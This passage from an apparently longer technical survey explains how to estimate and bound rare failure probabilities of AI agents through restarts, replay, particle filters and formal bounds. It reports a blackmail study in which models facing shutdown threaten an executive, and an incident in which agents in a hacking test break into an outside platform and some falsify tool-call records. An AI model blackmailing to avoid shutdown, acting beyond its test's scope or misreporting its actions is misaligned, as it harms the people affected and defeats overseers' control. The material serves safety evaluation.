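*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to divide the responsibility for a failure among the steps. (The paper plots the probability of success, so its curves fall where these rise.) For a rare failure, the division depends on whether changes in probability are measured as differences or as ratios. The deletion command adds more to the cleanup agent's failure probability than the shortcut plan does (0.7 compared with 0.297), but the plan multiplies that probability by more (97 compared with 3.3).

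A rise is also measured against what the agent usually does. If the agent never makes a backup, the curve will be flat at the step where it could have made one, even though a backup would have saved the data. To test whether a different action would have prevented the failure, the investigator has to make the agent take that action and then let the run continue.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restored saved states from failed runs of simulated robots and tried different continuations. In one setting, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a state from which the robot was likely to succeed at least half the time if it carried on. The number rose to 34 when the researchers could also have the robot perform a scripted recovery movement. In other settings, the same movement made success less likely. A high point on the curve therefore means that this agent will probably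 fail if nobody intervenes, but an intervention might still prevent the failure.

### Getting back to the overall failure rate

To turn the 0.3 into an overall rate, the investigator needs to know how often fresh runs reach a comparable state. Let $C$ be the event that a run reaches one, which here means that the agent plans a shortcut. Then

$$p=P(C)\,P(F\mid C)+P(\text{not }C)\,P(F\mid\text{not }C).$$

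We can estimate $P(C)$ from fresh runs, which can stop as soon as the plan is finished, and $P(F\mid C)$ from restarts. For the cleanup agent, the product is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Estimating this product to within 10% would take about 12,000 short runs and 1,400 restarts, if all shortcut plans are equally risky.

The product leaves out failures by other routes. In the example these add only 0.000099, or 3% of the total, but one incident gives no information about how common they are. An agent may have a second, more common way to fail that no one has noticed yet.

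The exact logged prefix can't serve as the comparable state because any one long trace is so improbable that no fresh run will repeat it. Multiplying the prefix's probability by 0.3 correctly gives the chance of failing through that exact text, but this number has no practical use.

The investigator therefore needs a rule that covers many prefixes, such as "the plan removes a table without checking which programs use it". The rule may refer only to what has happened by the end of the prefix. A rule such as "the plan that led to the wrong deletion" would make $P(F\mid C)$ equal to one by definition. It is also best to settle the rule before looking at how the fresh runs end, because the investigator may otherwise adjust it to fit the failures.

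A broad rule groups together states with different risks, so restarts should begin from states that fresh runs reached, not from the incident's own state. Suppose half of all shortcut plans lead to the deletion with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.3. But five out of six failures after a shortcut follow the riskier kind of plan, so an incident's plan has an average failure probability of 0.43. Using that figure for the whole group would overstate the risk by 44%.

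### Why the incident doesn't count as a random sample

Adding the incident to a sample of fresh runs biases the estimated failure rate, because the incident is included only because it failed. Suppose an investigator does 300 fresh runs without a failure, adds the incident, and reports one failure in 301 runs, or 0.33%. This happens to be close to the cleanup agent's true rate, but the investigator would most likely get the same figure if the true rate were one in a million.

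Likewise, at each restart point, the original run's continuation must not count as one of the restarts. With eight restarts and a true failure probability of 0.3, adding the known failure would raise the average estimate from 0.3 to 0.38.

An investigator can estimate the failure rate from incidents if they know how many runs the incidents came from. If a company's logs cover a million comparable runs and one of them failed, the rate is probably near one in a million. This estimate tends to be too high if the company makes it only after noticing a failure. For example, an agent that averages 0.1 failures per million runs has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a million runs. If it fails once and the company then divides one by a million, the result is ten times the true rate. Unnoticed failures make the estimate too low.

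Choosing the most striking point on a curve is another form of selection. For 30 failed runs, Shen and colleagues picked the earliest point at which starting again from scratch seemed at least 10 percentage points better than continuing. Earlier runs suggested that 45% of the new attempts would succeed, but only 39% of 240 did. That gap could by itself be due to chance. However, for 13 of these runs the chosen point was the start of the run, so the new attempts repeated the earlier ones. They did worse in nine cases, the same in four and better in none, which suggests that Shen and colleagues had partly selected lucky results. An investigator who finds a sharp rise should therefore remeasure both ends of it with new restarts.

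### Rebuilding the state at a logged step

Restarting is simplest when someone saved the machine's full state during the run, as in the experiments that copy live agents. After an incident, investigators often have only a log. They can then start from a clean copy of the original environment and rerun the logged commands in order, which is called replay. The replay has to be isolated from outside systems, because sending a payment or an email again would repeat the harm.

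Replay can lead to a different state without any visible error, so it needs checks. Shen and colleagues compared every new output with the logged one, along with the exit code (which signals whether a command succeeded), the list of changed files and the state of the code repository. They first used 26 fixed rules to mask harmless differences in the outputs, such as timestamps and memory addresses. They discarded the run at the first remaining mismatch. Two machines can pass all these checks and still have different programs running in the background. Ordinary logs also seldom list every changed file, so an investigator may have only the outputs to compare.

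Replay worked for 70 (74%) of the 94 runs that Shen and colleagues tried. Most mismatches came from commands that print random values or list items in a varying order. Half of the mismatching runs had diverged by step 17. The runs were coding tasks in sealed containers without network access, so replay would probably work less often for an agent that uses live websites or a shared database.

The discarded runs are unlikely to be typical. Runs that failed because of exact timing or a randomly generated name are harder to replay, so a set of replayable failures contains too few of them.

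An event such as a timeout may not happen again during replay. If a read-only query timed out in the original run, the investigator can give the agent the logged error message, because the query did not change the database. If a write command timed out, the investigator first has to find out whether the change went through. After the restart, new events should occur at their real frequencies, but an outage under way at the logged step should still be under way when the agent resumes.

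The restart procedure can itself change the failure rate. One check is to restart from the beginning and compare the results with ordinary runs. Shen and colleagues did this for five runs and found no significant differences, but they used only eight restarts for each. For two of the five tasks, four of the eight ordinary runs had succeeded, so the difference would not have been significant even if all eight restarts had succeeded or all eight had failed.

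In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) restarted three GPT-5.6 models from 12 saved failures, for a total of 864 attempts. In 487 of them, the model didn't follow the test's protocol, and these attempts counted as failures. An investigator who looked only at the failure rate could wrongly conclude that the models couldn't recover from the saved states.

### The curves of 47 failed coding runs

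Shen and colleagues used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real bugs in open-source software. Their main agent used Qwen3.6-27B and could take up to 100 steps. A run failed if its fix did not pass the official tests, so the failures were unsolved tasks rather than harmful actions.

They ran the agent eight times on each task and kept the 21 tasks that it solved between two and six times. From these they took 47 failed runs that they could replay. They spread the restarts unevenly:

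| Purpose | Restarts |
|---|---|
| First look at the curve, every five to ten steps | 8 per point |
| Narrowing down an interval in which success fell by at least 0.25 | 8 per new point |
| Confirming the largest fall | 32 on each side |
| Finding the point after which the upper bound on success stays below 15% | 24 per point |
| Testing a step that an AI judge had marked as the mistake | 16 on each side |

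This took about 331 restarts per run on average, or 15,576 in total.

In one run, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Nine of 32 restarts from the end of step 5 succeeded. At step 6, the agent searched for a file belonging to the wrong part of the program, and none of the 32 restarts from the end of that step succeeded. The search was harmless, but the agent had adopted a wrong explanation of the bug at that step. Three AI judges placed the first mistake at step 17, where the agent stated this explanation in full, and a fourth placed it at step 49.

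A single sudden fall made up at least half of the total loss in only 17 of the 47 runs. In the other 30, the chance of success declined over several steps. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest fall only 28% of the time.

The judges were four OpenAI models that read each log and marked the earliest mistake. Shen and colleagues tested 95 distinct steps that the judges had marked. The estimated chance of success did not drop at 64 of them (67%), and it dropped by 0.2 or more at only four. With a second, weaker agent, the estimate did not drop at 63% of the tested steps.

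The judges were not necessarily wrong two-thirds of the time. About a quarter of their labels came after success had already become unlikely, so the success rate had little room to fall. Other marked steps may be real mistakes that the agent makes in nearly every run, which would not show up as a drop. With 16 restarts on each side, a real drop from 0.5 to 0.4 would also appear as no drop about a third of the time, by chance. Still, two of the judges also marked mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs. Reading a log is therefore a poor substitute for restarts for finding where failure became likely.

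Measuring small changes takes many more restarts than this. Xu and colleagues used a strict statistical rule to pick the best of several actions from the same saved state. When the true success rates differed by 0.06, they could almost never pick one, even with 512 runs per action. An ordinary significance test would still need around 1,100 restarts on each side of the comparison for an 80% chance of detecting a change in the rate from 0.50 to 0.56.

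The choice of tasks limits what the results show about incidents. Shen and colleagues left out tasks that the agent nearly always solved, because a failed run on such a task would be a rare outcome and most restarts from it would succeed until late in the run. But incidents usually involve an agent that normally works and has failed once. In the 47 runs, the largest fall typically came a little over a quarter of the way through, which may not hold for rare failures. The first look would also have to change, because eight restarts will usually contain no failures whether the failure probability is 1% or one in a million.

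The agent's reasoning mode was also off, so the recorded messages contained everything the model had received. Shen and colleagues therefore had no missing reasoning trace to account for.

### Restarting inside a reasoning trace

With a reasoning model, an investigator can also restart in the middle of a trace if the interface accepts a partial trace as the start of the output. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches* for four models, using a test where the model handles a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive plans to shut the model down that afternoon and is having an affair. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence in those traces.

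To find out which sentences affected the outcome, the researchers compared the outcomes when each sentence stayed in place with the outcomes when the model wrote something with a different meaning instead. They also kept resampling until the sentence's idea was absent from the whole trace, because models often return to an idea a few sentences later.

Some traces contained statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these ideas took only about one to four rounds of resampling and hardly changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, though an investigator could easily take them for the motive. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. Macar and colleagues don't rule out a role for self-preservation, since a model's written reasoning may not match its internal processing.

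They also compared text sampled from the model at a given point in a trace with text inserted from elsewhere. In the blackmail test and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. These sentences had little effect on the outcome, whether they were handwritten, came from another model or came from a different trace by the same model. The effects were much larger when the researchers sampled replacements from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning. For some kinds of sentence, the harmful behavior disappeared.

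In the blackmail test, 25–28% of the outside insertions had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11% of the model's own replacements. A model may ignore or contradict a sentence that doesn't fit its reasoning. The result may differ for other models and other kinds of insertion, but it is a good reason not to fill a gap in a log with reasoning that the investigator or another model considers plausible.

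These experiments are simpler than restarting an agent from an incident log because all the emails were in the prompt and the model wrote a single reply, so there was no environment to rebuild. The traces were chosen because they ended in blackmail, so the results do not give the overall blackmail rate. The method also requires a lot of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a 50-sentence trace requires 5,000 continuations, but 100 per sentence are too few to measure a failure probability much below 1%.

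### When the log doesn't contain the reasoning

Many logs contain the agent's commands and their results but not its reasoning. If the agent's input during the original run included its earlier reasoning, a restart from only the visible messages gives it a different input.

Suppose the cleanup agent's first command lists the table names without checking which programs use them. The agent issues this command after 80% of shortcut plans and 1% of careful ones. Its risk of deleting the wrong table still depends only on the plan. In the logged run the plan was a shortcut, but the log contains the command and not the plan.

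If the investigator restores only the visible messages, the agent has to plan again. If the earlier command doesn't influence the new plan, 1% of the new plans are shortcuts and the failure rate is 0.0031, compared with the true value of 0.3 for this run.

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that a trace can carry information that is no longer in the prompt. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of each trace, and let the model continue. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the effect did not come from any single sentence. Replacing a missing trace with a short summary may therefore lose much of its influence.

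The investigator can partly repair the gap by generating the reasoning again. They restore the visible messages from before the logged action, let the model reason and act many times, and keep only the traces that lead to the logged action. With $v$ for the visible messages, $z$ for the missing trace and $a$ for the logged action, the traces they keep follow the distribution

$$p(z\mid v,a)=\frac{p(z\mid v)\,p(a\mid v,z)}{p(a\mid v)}.$$

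In the example, the agent issues the logged command in 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.79% of attempts. About 45% of the traces that lead to this command are shortcuts, so restarting from these traces gives a failure rate of 0.134.

| What the investigator restores | Failure rate after the restart |
|---|---|
| Visible messages and the original shortcut plan | 0.3 |
| Visible messages and new traces that lead to the logged command | 0.134 |
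| Visible messages only | 0.0031 |

0.134 is the correct answer for someone who knows only the visible log. It is an average over all the traces that could have led to the command, and sampling cannot reveal which one the agent wrote.

On average, the investigator has to generate $1/p(a\mid v)$ traces (56 in the example) for each one they keep, and discard the rest. They need more when the command has many equivalent wordings. Accepting any command with the same effect reduces the number, although the traces then fit the log a little less closely.

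The cost grows quickly if the reasoning from several steps is missing. If the agent repeats each logged action 20% of the time, it will repeat ten in a row about once in 10 million attempts. A better approach is to work step by step with, say, 1,000 partial histories:

1. Generate new reasoning for the current step in each history.
2. Score the logged action after each new trace, and use its probability as a weight.
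3. Draw 1,000 histories from the current ones, with chances proportional to their weights.
4. Add the logged action and its logged result to all of them, and move on to the next step.

This method is a particle filter. It needs 10,000 traces for ten steps instead of many millions. The logged results need no weights as long as they depend only on the actions and the environment, not the hidden reasoning. The estimate has a small bias that shrinks as the number of histories grows. A few histories can also end up with much of the weight. In the example, only about ten of the 1,000 traces contain shortcuts, but they receive 45% of the weight. After several steps, most of the surviving histories may descend from the same few early traces.

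This approach requires the evaluator to have permission to insert reasoning and to score a chosen action after it. Outsiders usually can't do either when the interface hides the reasoning. Some can still keep matching attempts and discard the rest, if the interface lets them pass hidden reasoning back to the model unread. Otherwise, the developer has to run the procedure or supply the original trace.

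### Investigations of real incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. They analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, all with the original reasoning. The main findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) include no failure rates from restarted runs, and none of the seven questions METR and OpenAI agreed on was about the probability of failure.

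METR could not have measured such a rate for the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated this internal model after the incident and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers. Most outside investigators have the opposite problem, since they may be able to run the model but can't see its reasoning.

Replay would also have been difficult. Many transcripts lacked small parts of the run, and individual actions had no timestamps, although METR could reconstruct approximate times. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified some tool calls, so the recorded command was not the one that ran. About 1,200 agents also influenced each other and shared a message board, so to restart one, an investigator would have to restore the board and either restart or simulate the others.

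The records contain something similar to a prefix failure probability. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. About 700 agents took part in total, a few percent at most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. But the 533 agents were not independent restarts, because they all read the same messages. If no agent had found the first way into Hugging Face, perhaps none would have attacked it.

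After the incident with Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute measured failure rates using 100 simulated exercises instead of restarting the original run. The results show how often models attack in similar situations, but they don't show how likely the attack was at each step of the real incident.

METR had asked for more access before its investigation. It proposed that investigators should be able to run the models involved and reconstruct their environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also wanted them to determine whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances, which was outside the scope of the August investigation. METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months. Restarts are possible only if the developer keeps the exact model version, the reasoning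 and a copy of the environment from the moment it discovers the incident.

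## Lower and upper bounds on the failure probability

Restarts, like the other methods so far, give an estimate that may be too high or too low. A bound is less informative, but it limits the failure probability from one side, either with certainty or with a stated confidence. Lower bounds are much easier to get than upper bounds. If a tester knows one path on which the cleanup agent deletes the wrong table, and can compute that path's probability, the failure probability is at least that high. To show that the failure probability is below some level, the tester has to account for every path that nobody has examined.

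The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that even if a red team searches for inputs that make a model fail and finds none, its process for generating inputs may still have a small probability of producing one.

### Adding up known failures

The simplest lower bound is the sum of the exact scores of distinct failing outputs. In the maintenance-script example, "drop orders" had a probability of 0.009. If "delete orders" has a probability of 0.004, the model fails at least 1.3% of the time.

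When the model produces a reasoning trace, each entry is one trace together with its answer. Even a billion long traces cover almost none of the total probability, so the sum becomes useless.

If an agent run's score leaves out the probabilities of the tool results, it measures how likely the model is to take the logged actions given the logged results. This score is a valid lower bound on the failure probability in a frozen copy of the environment that always returns those results, but not in a live system.

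The golden-solution score, which Phuong and colleagues use as a last resort, is a bound of this kind. A person writes out one full solution, and the tester multiplies together the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the solution, with the tool results already in the input. If the solution has 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.5 each, the score is about 10<sup>−90</sup>. An agent could get the same score even if it completed the task in every run, using different words each time.

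In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) stop a reply once it is harmful. If nothing written later can undo the harm, every continuation is also harmful, so the tester can count the probability of the partial reply, which is higher than that of any single complete reply that begins with it. Their program grows a tree of partial replies, favoring those that are probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful replies. If the activations are misleading, the program finds fewer failures, but the bound remains valid.

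The tests covered four harmful requests on Phi-4 and Llama-3.2-3B, with replies of up to 128 tokens and a budget of about 1,000 tokens per test. The nonzero lower bounds ranged from 4 × 10<sup>−34</sup> to 1.3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no failures, so its lower bound was zero. For a request about robbing a bank, the highest lower bound was 1.3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> and the upper limit from sampling was 0.10. The true probability could be anywhere between these, a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

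These bounds also depend on the judge. In three of the four tests, the judge only checked for a few listed words. It counted one reply as harmful because it named a common networking package, though the reply first warned that hacking is illegal.

### Bounds from a proposal model

For long traces, sampling from a proposal model works better than listing failures. Let $q(z)$ be the probability of trace $z$ under the proposal, and let $p(z,F\mid x)=p(z\mid x)\,p(F\mid x,z)$ be the probability that the original model writes $z$ and then fails. If the proposal can produce every failing trace, then

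$$\log p(F\mid x)=\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(z,F\mid x)}{q(z)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\bigl[\log p(z,F\mid x)-\log q(z)\bigr].$$

The equality is importance sampling. The inequality is Jensen's inequality, which holds because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. If the proposal gives some failing traces zero probability, the equality becomes an inequality in the same direction, so the lower bound stays valid.

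The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence between the proposal's traces and those that the original model writes when it fails. For the cleanup agent, whose failure rate is 0.003099, a proposal that always plans the shortcut gives a bound of 0.0030. One that does so half the time gives 0.0011, and one that never does gives 0.000099. (These figures assume that the proposal words each kind of plan just as the original model does.)

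Averaging several traces before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound:

$$\log p(F\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K\sim q}\left[\log\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(z_k,F\mid x)}{q(z_k)}\right].$$

With the half-shortcut proposal, the bound rises from 0.0011 for one trace to 0.0018 for two and 0.0029 for ten.

Differences in wording loosen the bound much more. Suppose again that each token's log ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 2,000 tokens, the log weight has a variance of 20. If it is roughly normally distributed, the single-trace bound falls below the true value by half the variance, which is 10 nats, or a factor of about 22,000. The tester can still measure this loose bound easily because averages of logarithms are stable. With 100 traces, the standard error is about 0.45 nats, or a factor of 1.6. Closing the gap between the bound and the true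 value takes roughly as many traces as importance sampling does.

The bound also works for agents, because the environment factors cancel as they do in importance sampling. A run that doesn't fail would contribute the logarithm of zero, so the tester averages the log weights of only the failing runs and adds the logarithm of the proposal's failure rate. For the half-shortcut proposal, this gives a bound of 0.0030 on the failure probability.

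Zhou and colleagues use both forms of the bound in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* to train models to answer correctly. Their proposal model sees the question and a hint containing the answer, so it writes traces that are more likely to lead to that answer. They train the proposal model and the reasoning model in turn. To study failures instead, a tester could put the harmful action in the hint.

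But one of their approximations would make a failure estimate far too high. The probability ratio of a long trace varies so much that they replace it with its geometric mean per token, which is the 2,000th root for a trace of 2,000 tokens. They accept the resulting bias because it makes training steadier. If the proposal always plans the shortcut, the correct ratio for the cleanup agent is 0.01. Its 2,000th root is 0.998, so the estimate would be 0.299 instead of 0.003, which is close to the proposal's own failure rate and no longer a lower bound.

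Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uses a similar bound to search for prompts that bring out rare behavior. It trains agents to write such prompts by reinforcement learning. As Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains, an agent gets very little reward to learn from when the behavior is rare. Transluce therefore samples replies from a proposal model and rewards the agent with what it calls the propensity bound, or PRBO. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the reward for a prompt $x$ and a sampled reply $y$ as

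$$\lambda S(x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x),\qquad y\sim q(\cdot\mid x),$$

where $S$ is the judge's score and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The reward can rise as harmful replies become more likely under the original model, even before that model produces one.

The average reward is a lower bound on $\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[e^{\lambda S}]$, which isn't the log failure probability. It combines how often the behavior occurs with how strong it is, as the description of Transluce's work in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* also says. If $S$ is one for a failure and zero otherwise, a tester can convert an average reward $B$ into a bound on the failure probability:

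$$p\ge\frac{e^{B}-1}{e^{\lambda}-1}.$$

With $\lambda=10$ and $B=3$, for example, the failure probability is at least 0.0009.

Transluce used the bound to guide its search, but not to estimate the rates in its public catalog of odd behaviors. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) estimated each rate by sampling many new replies from the model and counting how often the behavior appeared. This was practical because even the rarer behaviors it describes appeared in about 1% of replies.

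### Why estimates of rare failures usually come out low

The bounds from a proposal hold for the average over many samples, so one batch can still give a value above the true probability. Markov's inequality limits how often this happens. Let $\hat p$ be any estimate that is unbiased and never negative, such as one from counting, importance sampling or splitting. If it were at least $p/\delta$ in more than a share $\delta$ of repetitions, those repetitions alone would raise its average above $p$. Therefore

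$$P\!\left(\hat p\ge\frac{p}{\delta}\right)\le\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\delta\hat p\le p)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The estimate multiplied by $\delta$ is a lower bound on the failure probability with confidence $1-\delta$. For example, an estimate of 0.003 gives a lower bound of 0.00015 at 95% confidence. The tester doesn't need to know the estimate's variance or how good the proposal is.

Repeating the whole estimate makes the bound much tighter. The chance that ten independent estimates are all at least 1.35 times the true probability is at most $1/1.35^{10}$, or just under 5%. The smallest of the ten, divided by 1.35, is therefore a 95% lower bound. The tester has to fix the number of repetitions in advance and include any estimates of zero, which make the bound zero.

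The same argument doesn't give an upper bound. An unbiased estimate can be zero in 999,999 repetitions out of a million and a million times $p$ in the other one, so an estimate of zero doesn't rule out any failure rate.

This asymmetry explains why estimates of rare failures tend to be too low. An estimate can be 100 times too high in at most 1% of repetitions, but it can be 100 times too low in nearly all of them. For example, the random grouping of stories by Liu and colleagues usually gave an estimate of zero.

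We can compute an upper limit on the failure probability if each run's contribution to the estimate has a known maximum. When we simply count failures, each run contributes at most one, so a batch of runs without a failure gives an upper limit. If half of the runs come from the original model and half from a proposal, the weights are at most two, so the 95% upper limit after $n$ runs without a failure is about $6/n$, twice the limit from $n$ ordinary runs.

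### Proving that paths are safe

The failure probability is at most one minus the total probability of the paths that the tester has proved safe. Suppose a tester can decide whether a path fails if it starts with a careful plan, but not if it starts with a shortcut. The careful paths that fail have a total probability of 0.000099, and the careful paths that are safe have a total probability of 0.989901. The failure probability is then between 0.000099 and 0.010099. The width of this interval, 0.01, is the probability of the undecided shortcut plans.

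Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute intervals like this for short replies. Their program works as follows:

1. Start with an empty reply, which is undecided and has a probability of one.
2. Pick the most probable undecided text. If it is a complete reply, have the judge classify it as safe or failing.
3. If it is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of every next token, and replace the text with its possible continuations.
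4. Stop when every undecided text has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, or when the budget runs out.

The total probability of failing replies is the lower bound, and adding the undecided probability gives the upper bound. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expanding texts reaches a given tolerance in fewer model passes.

In the worked example, a model has to write a command that lists files, and the reply fails if it contains certain dangerous commands. After eight passes, safe replies have a total probability of 58%, failing replies 9% and undecided texts 33%. The failure probability is therefore between 9% and 42%. If the judge can reject a reply as soon as a dangerous command appears, the lower bound rises to 17%.

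They also tested five models with 300 prompts per task. Most of the instructions in these prompts were designed to provoke failures. The table gives the average bounds, converted to failure probabilities.

| Model | Leaks a real email address (up to 16 tokens) | Continues a text toxically (up to 32 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3–48.7% | 9.2–31.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4–47.3% | 68.3–96.9% |
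| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.7–53.0% | 60.6–99.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.4–53.4% | 21.4–43.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.7–49.0% | 76.3–97.8% |

The email intervals are narrow because each model puts most of its probability on a few addresses, so 15 to 26 passes per prompt were enough. The toxicity test took about 450 to 600 passes and still left 22–39% of the probability undecided. Sampling replies and adding up their exact scores did much worse. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, it gave an interval of 4.6–98.0% with over three times as many passes.

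All these failures are common. To prove that a failure happens less than once in a million replies, a tester has to reduce the undecided probability below one in a million, and the cost rises steeply long before that. For insecure code of up to 32 tokens, Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance for Qwen3-4B in two steps:

| Tolerance | Undecided probability | Model passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|
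| 0.01 | 39.3% | 219 |
| 0.001 | 24.7% | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 15.3% | 6,126 |

If this trend continued, reducing the undecided share to 0.1% would take over 100 billion passes per prompt.

The figures above are for the model's full distribution at temperature 1. With a sampler that uses temperature 0.7 and allows only the likelier tokens, the undecided share for insecure code fell from 24.8% to 1.1%, using about a quarter as many passes. A developer whose product uses such a sampler can verify that distribution directly.

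The bounds are still too wide to be useful for long reasoning traces. At 0.5 nats per token, a typical prefix falls below a probability of 0.001 after about 14 tokens, so a program with that tolerance would stop there. At 0.134 nats, it would stop after about 52. Almost every trace would still be undecided, and the interval would run from nearly zero to nearly one. An agent's run can be counted as a failure early if the agent issues a dangerous command, but it can be counted as safe only when no possible continuation fails, which usually means following it to the end.

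A tester can instead sample traces and compute an interval for the answer that follows each one. Wadhwa and colleagues did this for two reasoning models, with 50 traces for each of ten prompts per task. In the toxicity test, 301 traces of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse. The program could prove that the failure probability was at most 10% for only one of those traces. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and most wordings individually fell below the tolerance.

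Even perfect intervals for the answers would not show how risky the unsampled traces are. Suppose a tester samples 300 traces from the cleanup agent and proves that the risk after each is at most 0.0001. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of all traces are riskier than that, so the failure probability is at most about 1.01%. Scoring the answers exactly therefore gives about the same limit as 300 failure-free runs, which is 1%.

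The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid listing paths by analyzing the network's structure. In its example, an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each has a 1/100 probability of being active. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate of 10<sup>−40</sup>, which assumes that the features are independent. But all 20 may share one hidden cause, so the best upper bound that the separate probabilities allow is 1/100.

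### Limits set by the system

The surrounding system can limit failures whatever the model writes. If the cleanup agent's database account has no permission to delete tables, the server refuses the command, so the probability of a deletion through that account is zero. The tester can establish this bound without the weights or the reasoning trace, and it holds however long the trace is.

An agent that has to delete unused tables needs permission to delete them, but the developer can limit that permission to a list of tables that a person has checked. The agent can then delete the wrong table only if the list contains a mistake.

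A cap can also be above zero. Suppose a person has to approve each deletion and wrongly approves 2% of bad requests. If the agent can make one request per run, the failure probability is at most 2%, even if the agent always picks the wrong table. With five requests per run, the cap is 10%. Both caps assume that the 2% rate applies to the requests this agent would write, including persuasive and repeated ones.

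If a failure can happen in several ways, the tester adds up their caps. The sum is a valid cap on the total only if the list of ways is complete. For example, an agent that can't delete a table may be able to empty it row by row, find an administrator's password in a file, or get another program to delete it. Unexamined paths are a problem here too, but the tester has to list accounts, tools and network connections instead of texts, which a person can often do for a small system.

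The cap also holds only if the controls work as intended and the agent can't change them. An agent may reach systems outside its task, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. A cap applies to one deployment, not to the model. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that anyone who has a model's weights can remove external filters and guardrails.

An investigator can also check permissions. If the account in the log couldn't delete tables at the time, the logged command can't have caused the deletion, and the investigator has to look for another cause.

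| Bound | Direction | Access needed | What makes it loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores of known failing paths, including a golden solution | Lower | Token probabilities for supplied text, any reasoning trace, and the probabilities of tool results | Every wording and route that is not on the list |
| Search for harmful partial replies | Lower | Full weights | Harmful replies that the search did not reach |
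| Variational bound, with one or more traces | Lower, on average over samples | A proposal model, and token probabilities under both models | Differences between the proposal's traces and the original model's failing traces |
| Unbiased estimate multiplied by $\delta$ | Lower, with confidence $1-\delta$ | Whatever the estimate requires | A factor of 20 at 95% confidence, and estimates that are already too low |
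| Tree of prefixes | Both | Next-token probabilities after any prefix | Undecided texts, which hold almost all the probability for long traces |
| Tree of answers after sampled traces | Both, with a stated confidence | The same, plus sampled traces | Traces that nobody sampled, and undecided answers |
| Failure-free runs, or milestones that no run passes | Upper, with a stated confidence | Repeated runs, from prepared states for milestones | The number of runs, and for milestones the progress that an agent keeps between attempts |
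| System-level cap | Upper | Knowledge of permissions and other controls | Treating the agent as if it always attempts the failure |
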